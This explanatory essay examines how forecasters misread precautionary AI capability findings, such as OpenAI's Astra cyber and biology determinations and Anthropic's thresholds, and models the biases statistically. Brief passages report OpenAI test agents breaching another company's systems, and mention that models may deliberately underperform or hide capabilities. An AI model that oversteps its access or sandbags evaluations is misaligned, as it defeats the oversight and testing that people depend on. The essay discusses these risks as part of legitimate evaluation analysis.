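# Misreading precautionary AI capability findings as best estimates in forecasting

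## What a precautionary finding states and what a forecast needs

In a precautionary capability finding, an AI developer states that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability in one of its models and will therefore apply the safeguards it designed for models that do have that capability. The best-known findings concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. Safety staff write these findings to justify a decision about safeguards, but forecasters, journalists and people who chart AI trends read them to learn how capable the model is and how soon a more capable one will follow.

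Developers publish many of these findings in a system card (some call it a model card or model report), which accompanies a new model and gives its test results and the developer's safety judgements. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it tests for severe risks, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for deploying each major model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The safety judgements are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards.

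### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

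A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

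These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising the Framework after its test agents broke into another AI company's systems.

Until 2026, the policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These are sets of safeguards, though a name like "ASL-3" sounds like a grade of capability. ASL-2 referred to one set of required measures and ASL-3 to a more stringent set for more capable models, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it introduced version 3.0 of the policy. The company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while stating that it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold.

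Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the earlier levels with a table of thresholds and the safety arguments a developer should make at each. The policy still uses "ASL-3 protections" as the name for a package of content filters, access controls and security measures. In version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 2026, the threshold closest to OpenAI's High level in biology covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

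A separate Anthropic threshold covers novel weapons, and its definition changed between April and July 2026. In the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualified if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage needed only to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Both definitions appear under the same heading, but they set different tests, so a forecaster can't directly compare "crossed" and "not crossed" verdicts from the two versions.

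### From a test score to a decision about safeguards

Developers use proxies to test biological thresholds, because a direct test would mean asking a novice to build a weapon. One such proxy is a set of questions about how to troubleshoot the laboratory procedures involved.

OpenAI starts by running automated proxy tests on every model that the Framework covers. For each test, the company sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence from expert attempts at misuse, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. It weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were,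 and then recommends safeguards to the company's leadership.

A scale of proxy scores can have two lines, a rule-out line and a rule-in line. If a model scores below the rule-out line, the developer judges the capability absent. For example, a model that fails textbook questions about laboratory work could hardly coach a novice through the work itself. If a model scores above the rule-in line, the developer judges the capability present, because the model has done something close enough to the dangerous task. OpenAI's indicative threshold works like a rule-out line. If a model scores below it, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. A score above it leaves the question open. OpenAI has no single passing score for ruling a capability in and relies on the totality of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it cannot yet specify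 in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic calls the area between the lines the "zone of ambiguity" and places its own models there for biology. The models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results aren't enough for a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

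For a model in that zone, the policies place the burden of proof on those arguing that it does not cross the threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep a model at ASL-2 if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly described the chief executive's job under the 2024 version as approving or rejecting a report that argues the new model does not cross the threshold. If staff cannot make that argument, the company makes a precautionary determination and applies the safeguards.

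The same safeguards can thus apply to a model that has shown the dangerous ability and to one that has only become too good for the easy tests. An outsider who sees only the safeguards cannot tell these models apart. Safeguards are even less informative at Google's AI laboratory, which applies mitigations as part of standard development, before a model reaches its thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025).

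### Elicitation

A model's position on the scale also depends on how hard the testers tried to get it to show its full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more computing time, further training or a better harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts).

Write *S*(*e*) for the score a model gets under a test set-up *e*. The ability that matters for safety is the best score that any realistic set-up could produce,

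*C* = max over *e* of *S*(*e*).

A test with one set-up *e*₀ yields *S*(*e*₀), which is at most *C*, leaving aside luck in the test. The difference, *C* − *S*(*e*₀), is the elicitation gap. Success with one set-up is enough to show that the model can do the task, but failure would show that it can't only if the testers had tried every set-up worth trying, which they never have.

A model's test score can be far below what it achieves with better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A forecaster who had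 used the 5% figure to chart AI progress would have underestimated the model because the first harness was weak.

Developers know that their tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI tests its models at the highest settings, using a variant that rarely refuses and the best harnesses it has, but still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", meaning that the true capability is at least that high. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted in its policy update log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having missed much was low. A model might also hide what it can do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

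A test that fails to elicit a capability still provides some evidence. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need not find the model's true maximum, as long as they do better than the attackers would. If a well-funded team with full access to a model tries for months and fails, an amateur will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this condition, but they could with more effort.

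Success on a proxy test shows only the ability that the test measured, and the real task may be much harder. Success may also reflect memory of the training data. When OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, the company worried that the model had seen the material in training and built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. The same score can therefore understate the proxy skill because elicitation was weak and overstate the dangerous capability because the proxy was easy.

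### Four statements that sound alike

Astra is a convenient example, because OpenAI made different statements about its cyber capability within a month.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A developer can say this when the evidence is too weak to show that a capability is absent, without believing that the capability is more likely than not to be present. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

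By 1 September OpenAI had changed its claim, saying in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model meets the Critical threshold. A developer who says that a model has a capability needs positive evidence, which others can then examine, and OpenAI described some. Astra had built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. Deciding whether the model meets the threshold still takes judgement, since the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the post describes only a few targets. But the claim is about the model, so it could turn out to be false, which is hardly possible for "we could not rule it out".

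OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls by 7 August, 25 days before it announced the finding. It moved to isolated test environments and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. A reader who took the August statement as a finding guessed right about Astra, but the statement would have been the same if the later tests had produced the opposite result.

"It is approaching the threshold" describes a model as below the threshold and moving toward it. OpenAI used the phrase in its August post to describe its models' biological abilities in June 2025. The phrase provides part of a forecast but lacks a date. It also does not always rule out that the model has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has written of models that had clearly approached its thresholds while it was still unsure whether they had passed them.

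"We found no evidence of it" commits the author to the least, because it only reports test results, which are only as informative as the elicitation behind them. Developers often go further and assert that a capability is absent. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported and endorsed its Safety Advisory Group's judgement that neither model reaches High in any of the three areas. Such a judgement can be a close call. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. That caveat is probably more useful to a forecaster than the determination itself.

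Some wordings fall between the four. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, summarises the verdict on known chemical and biological weapons as "threshold likely crossed". "Likely" expresses a probability, which is much closer to what a forecaster wants.

### The safety officer's question and the forecaster's

A safety officer has to give a yes-or-no answer on whether it is safe to proceed without the safeguards. When a missed weapon would do far more harm than an unneeded filter, even a modest probability that the model has the capability is enough to justify answering no. "We could not rule it out" is therefore compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance that the model has the capability.

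A forecaster has to estimate how capable the model is now and when it will reach the next level. This requires a best estimate with no safety margin added, a range of error on both sides, earlier estimates on the same scale, and the date the capability arrived. A precautionary determination supplies none of these. It only places the model on one side of a threshold that the developer may move, and its date is when the developer made the decision. Even a published number can include a safety margin. When a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, one of the responses OpenAI lists is to use "a conservative upper bound" of its results. A forecaster who plotted that figure would be plotting the margin along with the capability. Better tests of today's model would not be enough either, since Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot reliably predict the specific capabilities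 of future systems.

Forecasters can over-read a precaution by treating a developer's decision to apply safeguards as a measurement that the capability is present, even though the developer made that decision because it could not rule the capability out. They can also under-read a weak test by treating a score obtained with little elicitation as an unbiased measure of the model's ability, when it is a lower bound.

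Over-reading tends to date a capability too early, and under-reading tends to date it too late. The effect on a forecast of the next level can be the opposite. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that in February 2026 it had deployed the first model it "treated as High capability" in cybersecurity. "Treated as" describes a decision about safeguards, so the model may not have reached High. Measured from February to the Critical finding of September, the step from High to Critical seems to have taken about seven months. If no model reached High until May, the step took four months, and a forecaster who had accepted the February date would expect the next level too late.

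## Statistical theory: how safety margins and weak testing shift a forecast

How early a precautionary determination comes depends on what each kind of mistake would cost the developer. Suppose that safeguards cost *K* in money, delay and wrongly refused requests, and that releasing a dangerous model without them costs *L*. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, a developer that goes without safeguards expects to lose *pL*. One that applies them loses *K* whether or not the model is dangerous, as long as the safeguards work. Applying them is the cheaper choice when

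*p* > *K*/*L*.

If *K* is a tenth of *L*, the developer should act at any probability above 10%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm at the same cost, the threshold doubles to 20%. Here, a "flag" means a determination made under this rule.

The rule needs a figure for each cost. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strongest form of precaution gives no direction, because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the terms used here, a developer that set *K* to zero would have to flag every model with any chance of being dangerous.

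*L* can also include losses beyond the harm itself, such as blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives too much weight to errors of commission (approving a harmful drug) relative to errors of omission (holding back a good one), partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI developer with the same fear would flag a capability at a lower probability than the harm alone would justify.

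### The same rule in economic forecasting

Economists call this problem asymmetric loss, meaning an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. A firm that predicts too little demand for its product loses sales and customers, while one that predicts too much pays for extra production and storage. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, use this example to argue that there is no reason the two costs should be equal.

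In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2001, first published in 1969), Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast so that it tends to err in the less harmful direction. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the constant can be zero when errors of the same size are equally harmful in either direction.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) worked out how large the shift should be in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. If each unit of under-prediction incurs a loss of *a* and each unit of over-prediction a loss of *b*, the best single forecast is the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the forecaster's distribution. When the losses are equal, this is the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. When the loss from under-prediction is nine times as large, it is the 90th percentile.

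The two rules agree. A developer with *K*/*L* = 0.1 loses *K* on a false alarm. If it misses a danger, it loses *L* but saves *K*, so its net loss is *L* − *K*, or nine times *K*. The 90th percentile of its estimate reaches the threshold exactly when the probability of being above the threshold reaches 10%.

### How early the flag comes

To turn this into dates, measure capability *C* in doublings. One doubling might be a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Let *T* be the threshold and *m* the developer's best estimate of *C*, with a normal (bell-shaped) error of standard deviation σ. The probability that the model is above the threshold is

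P(*C* > *T*) = Φ((*m* − *T*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability reaches 10% when *m* is 1.28σ below *T*. If σ is one doubling, the developer raises the flag once its best estimate comes within 1.28 doublings of the threshold.

If capability doubles every four months, the best estimate will reach the threshold 1.28 × 4, or about five, months after the flag. A forecaster who reads the flag as the crossing date therefore puts the crossing about five months too early. With a doubling every seven months, the error would be about nine months.

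The table gives the lead in months for other cost ratios and other degrees of uncertainty, still at four months per doubling.

| *K*/*L* | σ = half a doubling | σ = one doubling | σ = two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 0.10 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These leads assume that capability rises smoothly and that the developer flags a model as soon as the rule allows. In practice, capability jumps with each release. If each release is one doubling better than the last, the best estimate for the first flagged model will be between 0.28 and 1.28 doublings below the threshold, and the lead will be between one and five months.

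A forecaster can't correct for the margin by subtracting the same number of months from every flag. Christoffersen and Diebold's main point is that the best amount of bias changes over time with the forecaster's uncertainty. In the table, doubling σ doubles the lead. They also solve a case in which losses grow roughly exponentially on the dangerous side, which may describe a catastrophe better. In that case, the margin grows with the square of σ, so doubling σ quadruples the margin. As models outgrow the easy tests, developers become less sure what their models can do, so a flag raised under the same policy will come earlier relative to the crossing.

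The margin may also be larger than the cost ratio implies, because caution can enter at several steps. In the 1980s, US agencies estimated cancer risks using many cautious assumptions about emissions, exposure and the effect of a dose. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out in *The Perils of Prudence* that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

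An AI developer can build up margins in the same way. It might assume that the real task is no harder than the proxy, that attackers will elicit the model's capabilities as well as its own staff do, and that it should use the top of the error range as the score. Five such assumptions, each overstating capability by one doubling, would bring the flag forward by 20 months, even before the developer applied a cost ratio.

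Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that uneven caution did more damage than caution itself. Suppose that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A forecaster who ranks developers, or compares biology with cybersecurity, by when capabilities were flagged can get the order wrong for the same reason.

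In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency disputed the claim that risk assessors are overcautious. The formula cannot settle whether AI developers are overcautious either, because it gives the size of the margin only for an assumed cost ratio and uncertainty, and developers publish neither.

### Intervals that start or end with a flag

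Forecasters often care more about the time between two thresholds than the date of either, because they can use it to estimate how fast capability is growing. Suppose two thresholds are three doublings apart and models take 12 months to get from one to the other. A developer flags the first threshold five months early as a precaution, then measures the crossing of the second. The announcements are 17 months apart, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of four. A forecaster who uses that rate to predict a third threshold, another three doublings away, will place it five months too late. The interval between OpenAI's precautionary High and affirmed Critical designations in cybersecurity is of this kind.

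A developer can demonstrate a capability only after the model has it, so the measured date tends to be late, which lengthens the interval further.

The bias reverses when the interval runs from a measured crossing to a flag for the next threshold. The same 12 months then shrink to about seven, and capability seems to double every 2.3 months. Two flags in a row give the right interval only if their margins are equal. If σ grows from one doubling to two between them, the first flag is five months early and the second is ten months early, so the interval again appears to be seven months.

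### How far a flag should move a forecaster

A flag is still evidence. What it is worth depends on how often the developer would have raised it anyway. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold. She thinks that the developer would certainly flag most dangerous models, say 95% of them, but would also flag 40% of models that are below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the flag is

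(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.19/0.51 = 37%.

The flag nearly doubled the forecaster's probability that the model had crossed the capability threshold, but that probability is still below 50%. If she had treated the flag as a measurement, she would have raised it to 100%.

If the developer tests the model and raises no flag, the same figures give a probability of 0.01/0.49, or about 2%. The absence of a flag lowers the odds by a factor of 12, whereas a flag raises them by a factor of about 2.4. Not flagging a model is stronger evidence than flagging it because a cautious rule misses few dangerous models but raises many false alarms.

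The figures of 95% and 40% are only illustrative, but the flagging rule produces similar ones. Suppose that the developer's estimate equals the true capability plus a normal error of one doubling, and that it flags whenever the estimate is within 1.28 doublings of the threshold. The chance of a flag for a model of capability *C* is then

P(flag | *C*) = Φ((*C* − *T*)/σ + 1.28).

A model at the threshold is flagged 90% of the time. The rate falls to 61% for a model one doubling below the threshold, 24% at two doublings below, and 4% at three. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a model is not far below the threshold, but weak evidence about whether it has reached the threshold.

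If the forecaster's uncertainty about *C* before the flag has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, still with a 20% probability that *C* is above the threshold, the chance of a flag averages 97% when *C* is above the threshold and 39% when it is below. The flag raises her probability that *C* is above the threshold to 38%. It also raises her central estimate of *C* by about one doubling, to 0.3 doublings below the threshold, a gap of only about a month of progress. The crossing date is less wrong here than in the earlier example because she does not know that the developer flagged the model at the first opportunity. If she now treats the crossing as a fact, her larger mistake is being certain, since her estimate could still be off by more than a doubling in either direction.

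How much a flag should shift a forecast depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the developer flags only 10% of the models below the threshold, a flag should raise the forecaster's probability that a model has reached the threshold from 20% to 70%. If the developer flags every model, the probability should stay at 20%. Google DeepMind's routine early mitigations come close to flagging every model.

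Flags from two developers are not independent evidence if both relied on the same kind of proxy test. A forecaster who applied the update twice for two models of equal ability would reach 59%, but the second flag adds almost nothing if an easy test caused both.

### Weak tests: errors in level and errors in slope

In the reverse error, a forecaster takes a test score at face value. On the scale of doublings,

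*S* = *C* − *g*,

where *S* is the score and *g* is the elicitation gap. How this affects a forecast depends on whether the gap changes.

If every score is one doubling below true capability, and capability doubles every four months, the line of scores runs parallel to the line of true capability, four months behind it. This error in level doesn't affect the forecaster's estimate of the speed of progress, but it makes the predicted date for each threshold four months too late.

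If the gap between true capability and test scores changes over time, the slope of the scores is also wrong. Suppose capability doubles six times in 24 months, or once every four months. If the first tests miss two doublings and the last tests miss none, the scores rise by eight doublings and the doubling time looks like three months. The extra speed comes from better testing. If the gap instead grows from zero to two doublings, the scores rise by only four and the doubling time looks like six months. In general, the slope of the scores equals the slope of capability minus the rate at which the gap grows.

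Both errors affect forecasts at once. The table shows the result when a forecaster extends each line of scores from the end of the 24 months to a threshold that is actually three doublings, or 12 months, away.

| Elicitation gap over 24 months (doublings) | Rise in scores (doublings) | Apparent doubling time | Predicted wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 months | 12 months | None |
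| Constant at 1 | 6 | 4 months | 16 months | 4 months late |
| Shrinks from 2 to 0 | 8 | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months early |
| Grows from 0 to 2 | 4 | 6 months | 30 months | 18 months late |

A growing gap is by far the worst case. The forecast starts too low and then rises too slowly, and both errors make the predicted date too late. With a shrinking gap, the last score is accurate and the only error is that the slope is too steep. Weak testing can therefore make a forecast too early, but only if the testing was improving. The forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone which row of the table applies, and also needs to know how the testing changed.

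One reason the gap can grow is that hard tests are expensive. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated evaluators who cannot afford all the tasks they need. He estimated from existing data that running a model on a task costs about twice as much when the task would take a human twice as long. He then projected models from 2025 to 2030, with ability doubling roughly every seven months, and had the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first when money ran short. He used the simulation to estimate how long they would take to notice that a model had passed a time horizon of about two weeks.

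The answer depended on how evaluators summarised the results. Those who used a weighted percentage of solved tasks noticed the crossing late unless they had close to the full budget, and in some runs they never noticed it. Those who fitted a curve of success against task difficulty and read the time horizon from it had no such lag, even with large budget cuts. This is encouraging, but the test favoured curve fitting because the simulated models followed the same kind of curve that the method fits. The simulation also leaves out elicitation, and Bova lists how the bias varies with research time as something still to measure. Although a fitted curve can make up for missing hard tasks, it can't correct for a harness that lowers the model's performance on every task.

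### Why the errors do not cancel

For a single date, the early error from a flag and the late error from a weak score cancel out only if the safety margin happens to equal the elicitation gap. The margin depends on how uncertain the developer is and what it stands to lose from a wrong call, while the gap depends on the testers' skill, tools and budget.

Opposite errors are even less likely to cancel in a trend, because they fall on different points of the chart and add up in the slope. Suppose capability truly rises by three doublings in 12 months, a doubling time of four months. A forecaster takes the starting point from a weak test that scores one doubling too low, and the endpoint from a precautionary flag that he reads as a threshold crossing, which puts it 1.28 doublings too high. The apparent rise is then 5.28 doublings, and the doubling time looks like 2.3 months. If the flag comes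 first and the weak test second, the apparent rise is 0.72 doublings, and the doubling time looks like nearly 17 months.

A safety margin and weak elicitation offset each other in one situation, when a developer applies the margin to a raw score without first adjusting for weak elicitation. The margin then has to cover the elicitation gap as well. With a margin of 1.28 doublings and a gap of one, the developer raises the flag only about a month before the true crossing. With a gap of two doublings, it raises the flag almost three months after the crossing, despite the margin. Outsiders seldom know whether the developer adjusted the score first, so a forecaster can't assume that a flag was early, let alone early by just the right amount.

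### Entering scores and flags in a forecast

A score that shows only the minimum a model can do is a censored observation, which means the true value is known only to lie above or below some number. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until then. Capability scores need the same treatment because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best performance a model can give.

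The forecaster changes one term in the statistical model. Suppose the trend predicts a capability μ for a given date, with a scatter of τ around it. An ordinary regression uses the likelihood that an AI model is exactly at the score *S*, which penalises the trend equally for passing above or below *S*. A censored regression uses the probability that the AI model is at *S* or higher, which is Φ((μ − *S*)/τ), so the trend is not penalised for passing above *S*.

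If every observation is a lower bound, nothing in the data pulls the trend down, so the best-fitting line is infinitely high. The forecaster also needs evidence that limits capability from above. Some of it can come from models that a cautious developer tested and did not flag, since the lack of a flag is strong evidence that a model's capability was below the threshold. The rest has to come from a prior, meaning a stated belief about how much ability the test probably missed.

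Suppose the forecaster expects a gap of one doubling, give or take 0.75, and the score has a random error of 0.5. Her estimate of the capability is then *S* + 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Compared with taking the score at face value, this moves the predicted crossing four months earlier and adds an uncertainty of three and a half months either way. The natural evidence for such a prior is pairs of scores for the same model under weaker and stronger conditions. These pairs will tend to understate the gap, because the stronger score is itself a lower bound.

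More data will not remove the gap. If ten models ran in the same harness, their scores probably share much of the same gap, and averaging them reduces only the random error. The prior should also allow the gap to change over time. If a forecaster sees six doublings in 24 months but thinks the gap may have grown or shrunk by one doubling in that time, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.8 months.

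The forecaster should update on a flag using its likelihood, P(flag | *C*), from the formula given earlier. Since no developer publishes its cost ratio, the forecaster should spread probability over a range of margins. Ratios from 0.01 to 0.25 correspond to margins from 2.33 down to 0.67 standard deviations. A developer's statement that an AI model does meet the threshold needs a different likelihood, with a much lower chance of a false alarm.

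The flag in a system card depends partly on the scores in the same card. If a developer flags every model whose published score passes a set threshold, a forecaster who has already used the score learns nothing more from the flag. The forecast should therefore use the likelihood of the flag given the scores, which changes the forecast only to the extent that the developer knew something it did not publish.

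### Private information

Developers know more than they publish, which is an objection to discounting their flags. Staff see unpublished tests, work with the model for weeks before release, and may know how its successor is doing. An outsider who lowers a flag from 100% to 37% might seem to be overruling people with better evidence.

The likelihood can already account for this, because better evidence means fewer false alarms. If the developer's false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 40%, the forecaster's estimate rises from 20% to 70%. Reaching 95% would require a rate of about 1%. A developer that well informed would seldom need a precautionary determination, because it could usually say whether the model had the capability. When staff write that they could not rule something out, they are also reporting that their private evidence was inconclusive.

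A developer's interests also affect how informative a flag is. Fear of blame makes flags more common and so less informative. A developer that would lose customers by restricting a model has a reason to hold a flag back, so a flag it raises anyway deserves more weight.

Outsiders could measure these shifts if they had a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes. In 2002, Elliott and colleagues developed a method that uses such a record to estimate the relative weight on overprediction and underprediction that would make the forecasts rational. If a forecaster always reports the 90th percentile, for example, about 90% of outcomes will fall below the forecast, and that proportion reveals the relative weight. They applied the method to forecasts of G7 budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) stress in *Estimation and Testing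 of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* that the user doesn't need to see the forecasting model, which people outside an AI company can't see.

The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from the record because developers have raised only a few flags, their thresholds change, and later tests often fail to show whether a flagged model had the capability. Even a run of false alarms would not prove that a developer misjudges its models, since it may have good estimates and a low *K*/*L*. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that the standard tests have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one with asymmetric loss. Until there are more cases with known outcomes, each forecaster has to judge the false-alarm rate and should state that judgement.

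### Advisers and high quantiles

Another objection accepts the statistics but questions why an adviser should bother with a best estimate. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities mostly serve people who must make decisions. If a late warning is nine times as bad for a minister as an early one, then by Christoffersen and Diebold's result, the best single number for her is the 90th percentile.

The objection is correct if the adviser serves one person, faces one decision and may report only one number. It fails in other cases. One reason is that the same error harms some readers more than others. A minister planning defences may want the 90th percentile, while an investor who loses as much by being early as by being late wants the median. Neither can work out the figure they need from the other's without knowing the spread. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*,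 concludes that the forecaster generally needs to supply the whole predicted distribution.

Margins also accumulate when several people each add one. If the adviser reports the 90th percentile and the minister, taking it for a best estimate, adds an equal margin of her own, the total margin is 2.56 doublings, or ten months. Adding up high percentiles of a forecast's components can also overshoot the same percentile of the total. If a forecast is the sum of five independent quantities with normally distributed errors of equal variance, and the adviser uses the 90th percentile of each, the result is at about the 99.8th percentile of the total.

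Nichols and Zeckhauser answered a similar argument, that agencies should use high estimates because the public is averse to risk. They noted that many homeowners would pay $200 to insure against an expected loss of $100, but do so without assuming that their house will burn down. Risk aversion should influence the decision without making the estimate less accurate. Using high estimates can even increase the danger. For example, a regulator might have to choose between a chemical that carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and another that is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who went by the worst case would ban the second, although its expected risk is half as large.

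They wanted agencies to use the expected value, which is not quite the same as the most likely value. If a risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. The two values also differ for capability estimates, because an error that is symmetric in doublings becomes lopsided when converted to hours of work. With an error of one doubling, the mean time horizon is 27% longer than the median. That is about six weeks of progress, which is small compared with the margins discussed above, but an adviser should say whether she is giving the mean or the median.

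An adviser who gives the distribution can still provide both a cautious figure and a best estimate. In the first worked example, she can tell the safety officer that there is a one in ten chance the model is already over the threshold, and tell the investor that the most likely crossing date is five months away.

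## The developers' own statements and what later evidence showed

A forecaster who wants to know how often precautionary flags are false alarms has to find out what happened to the flagged models. OpenAI and Anthropic published about a dozen determinations on biology and cybersecurity between April 2025 and November 2026. Only one flag led to a finding that the same model had the capability. The developers kept the safeguards on the other flagged models without settling whether those models had the capability, and moved on to newer ones.

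### Biology at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area, but it described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June it warned that o3's successors might reach High. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in July, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. In both cases it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could give novices this kind of help.

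Within weeks of its June warning, OpenAI itself made the decision that seems to have confirmed the warning. That decision required only that OpenAI could not rule the capability out, so a forecaster who counts the warning as a success is measuring how well OpenAI predicts its own safeguards.

More than a year later, OpenAI still had no positive finding. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it concluded from its biology tests that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory studies of uplift (how much better people do a task with a model than without it) might change this conclusion.

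Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting informed the decision. Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI gave two scores for each test, one counting refusals as failures and one counting them as successes. The middle column, calculated from those two scores, excludes the refused questions.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
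| Virology questions, some with images | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI reported that Astra passed three of the four thresholds. The count is the same whether refused questions are treated as successes or excluded, but it falls to two if they are treated as failures. The safety margin in the scores therefore made little difference to the decision. The larger uncertainty is whether a model that can answer such questions can also coach a novice through the work. OpenAI also believes that models may have become too good for two of the tests, and it may retire them.

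The margin, which is 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit-knowledge test, matters more to someone charting progress. OpenAI warned that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests, and attributed most of the resulting jump in scores to safety training. A forecaster who plotted the adjusted scores would mistake more frequent refusals for greater knowledge of biology.

The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, also found uneven progress. Astra set a new high of 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test but scored 61.6% on another test, below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

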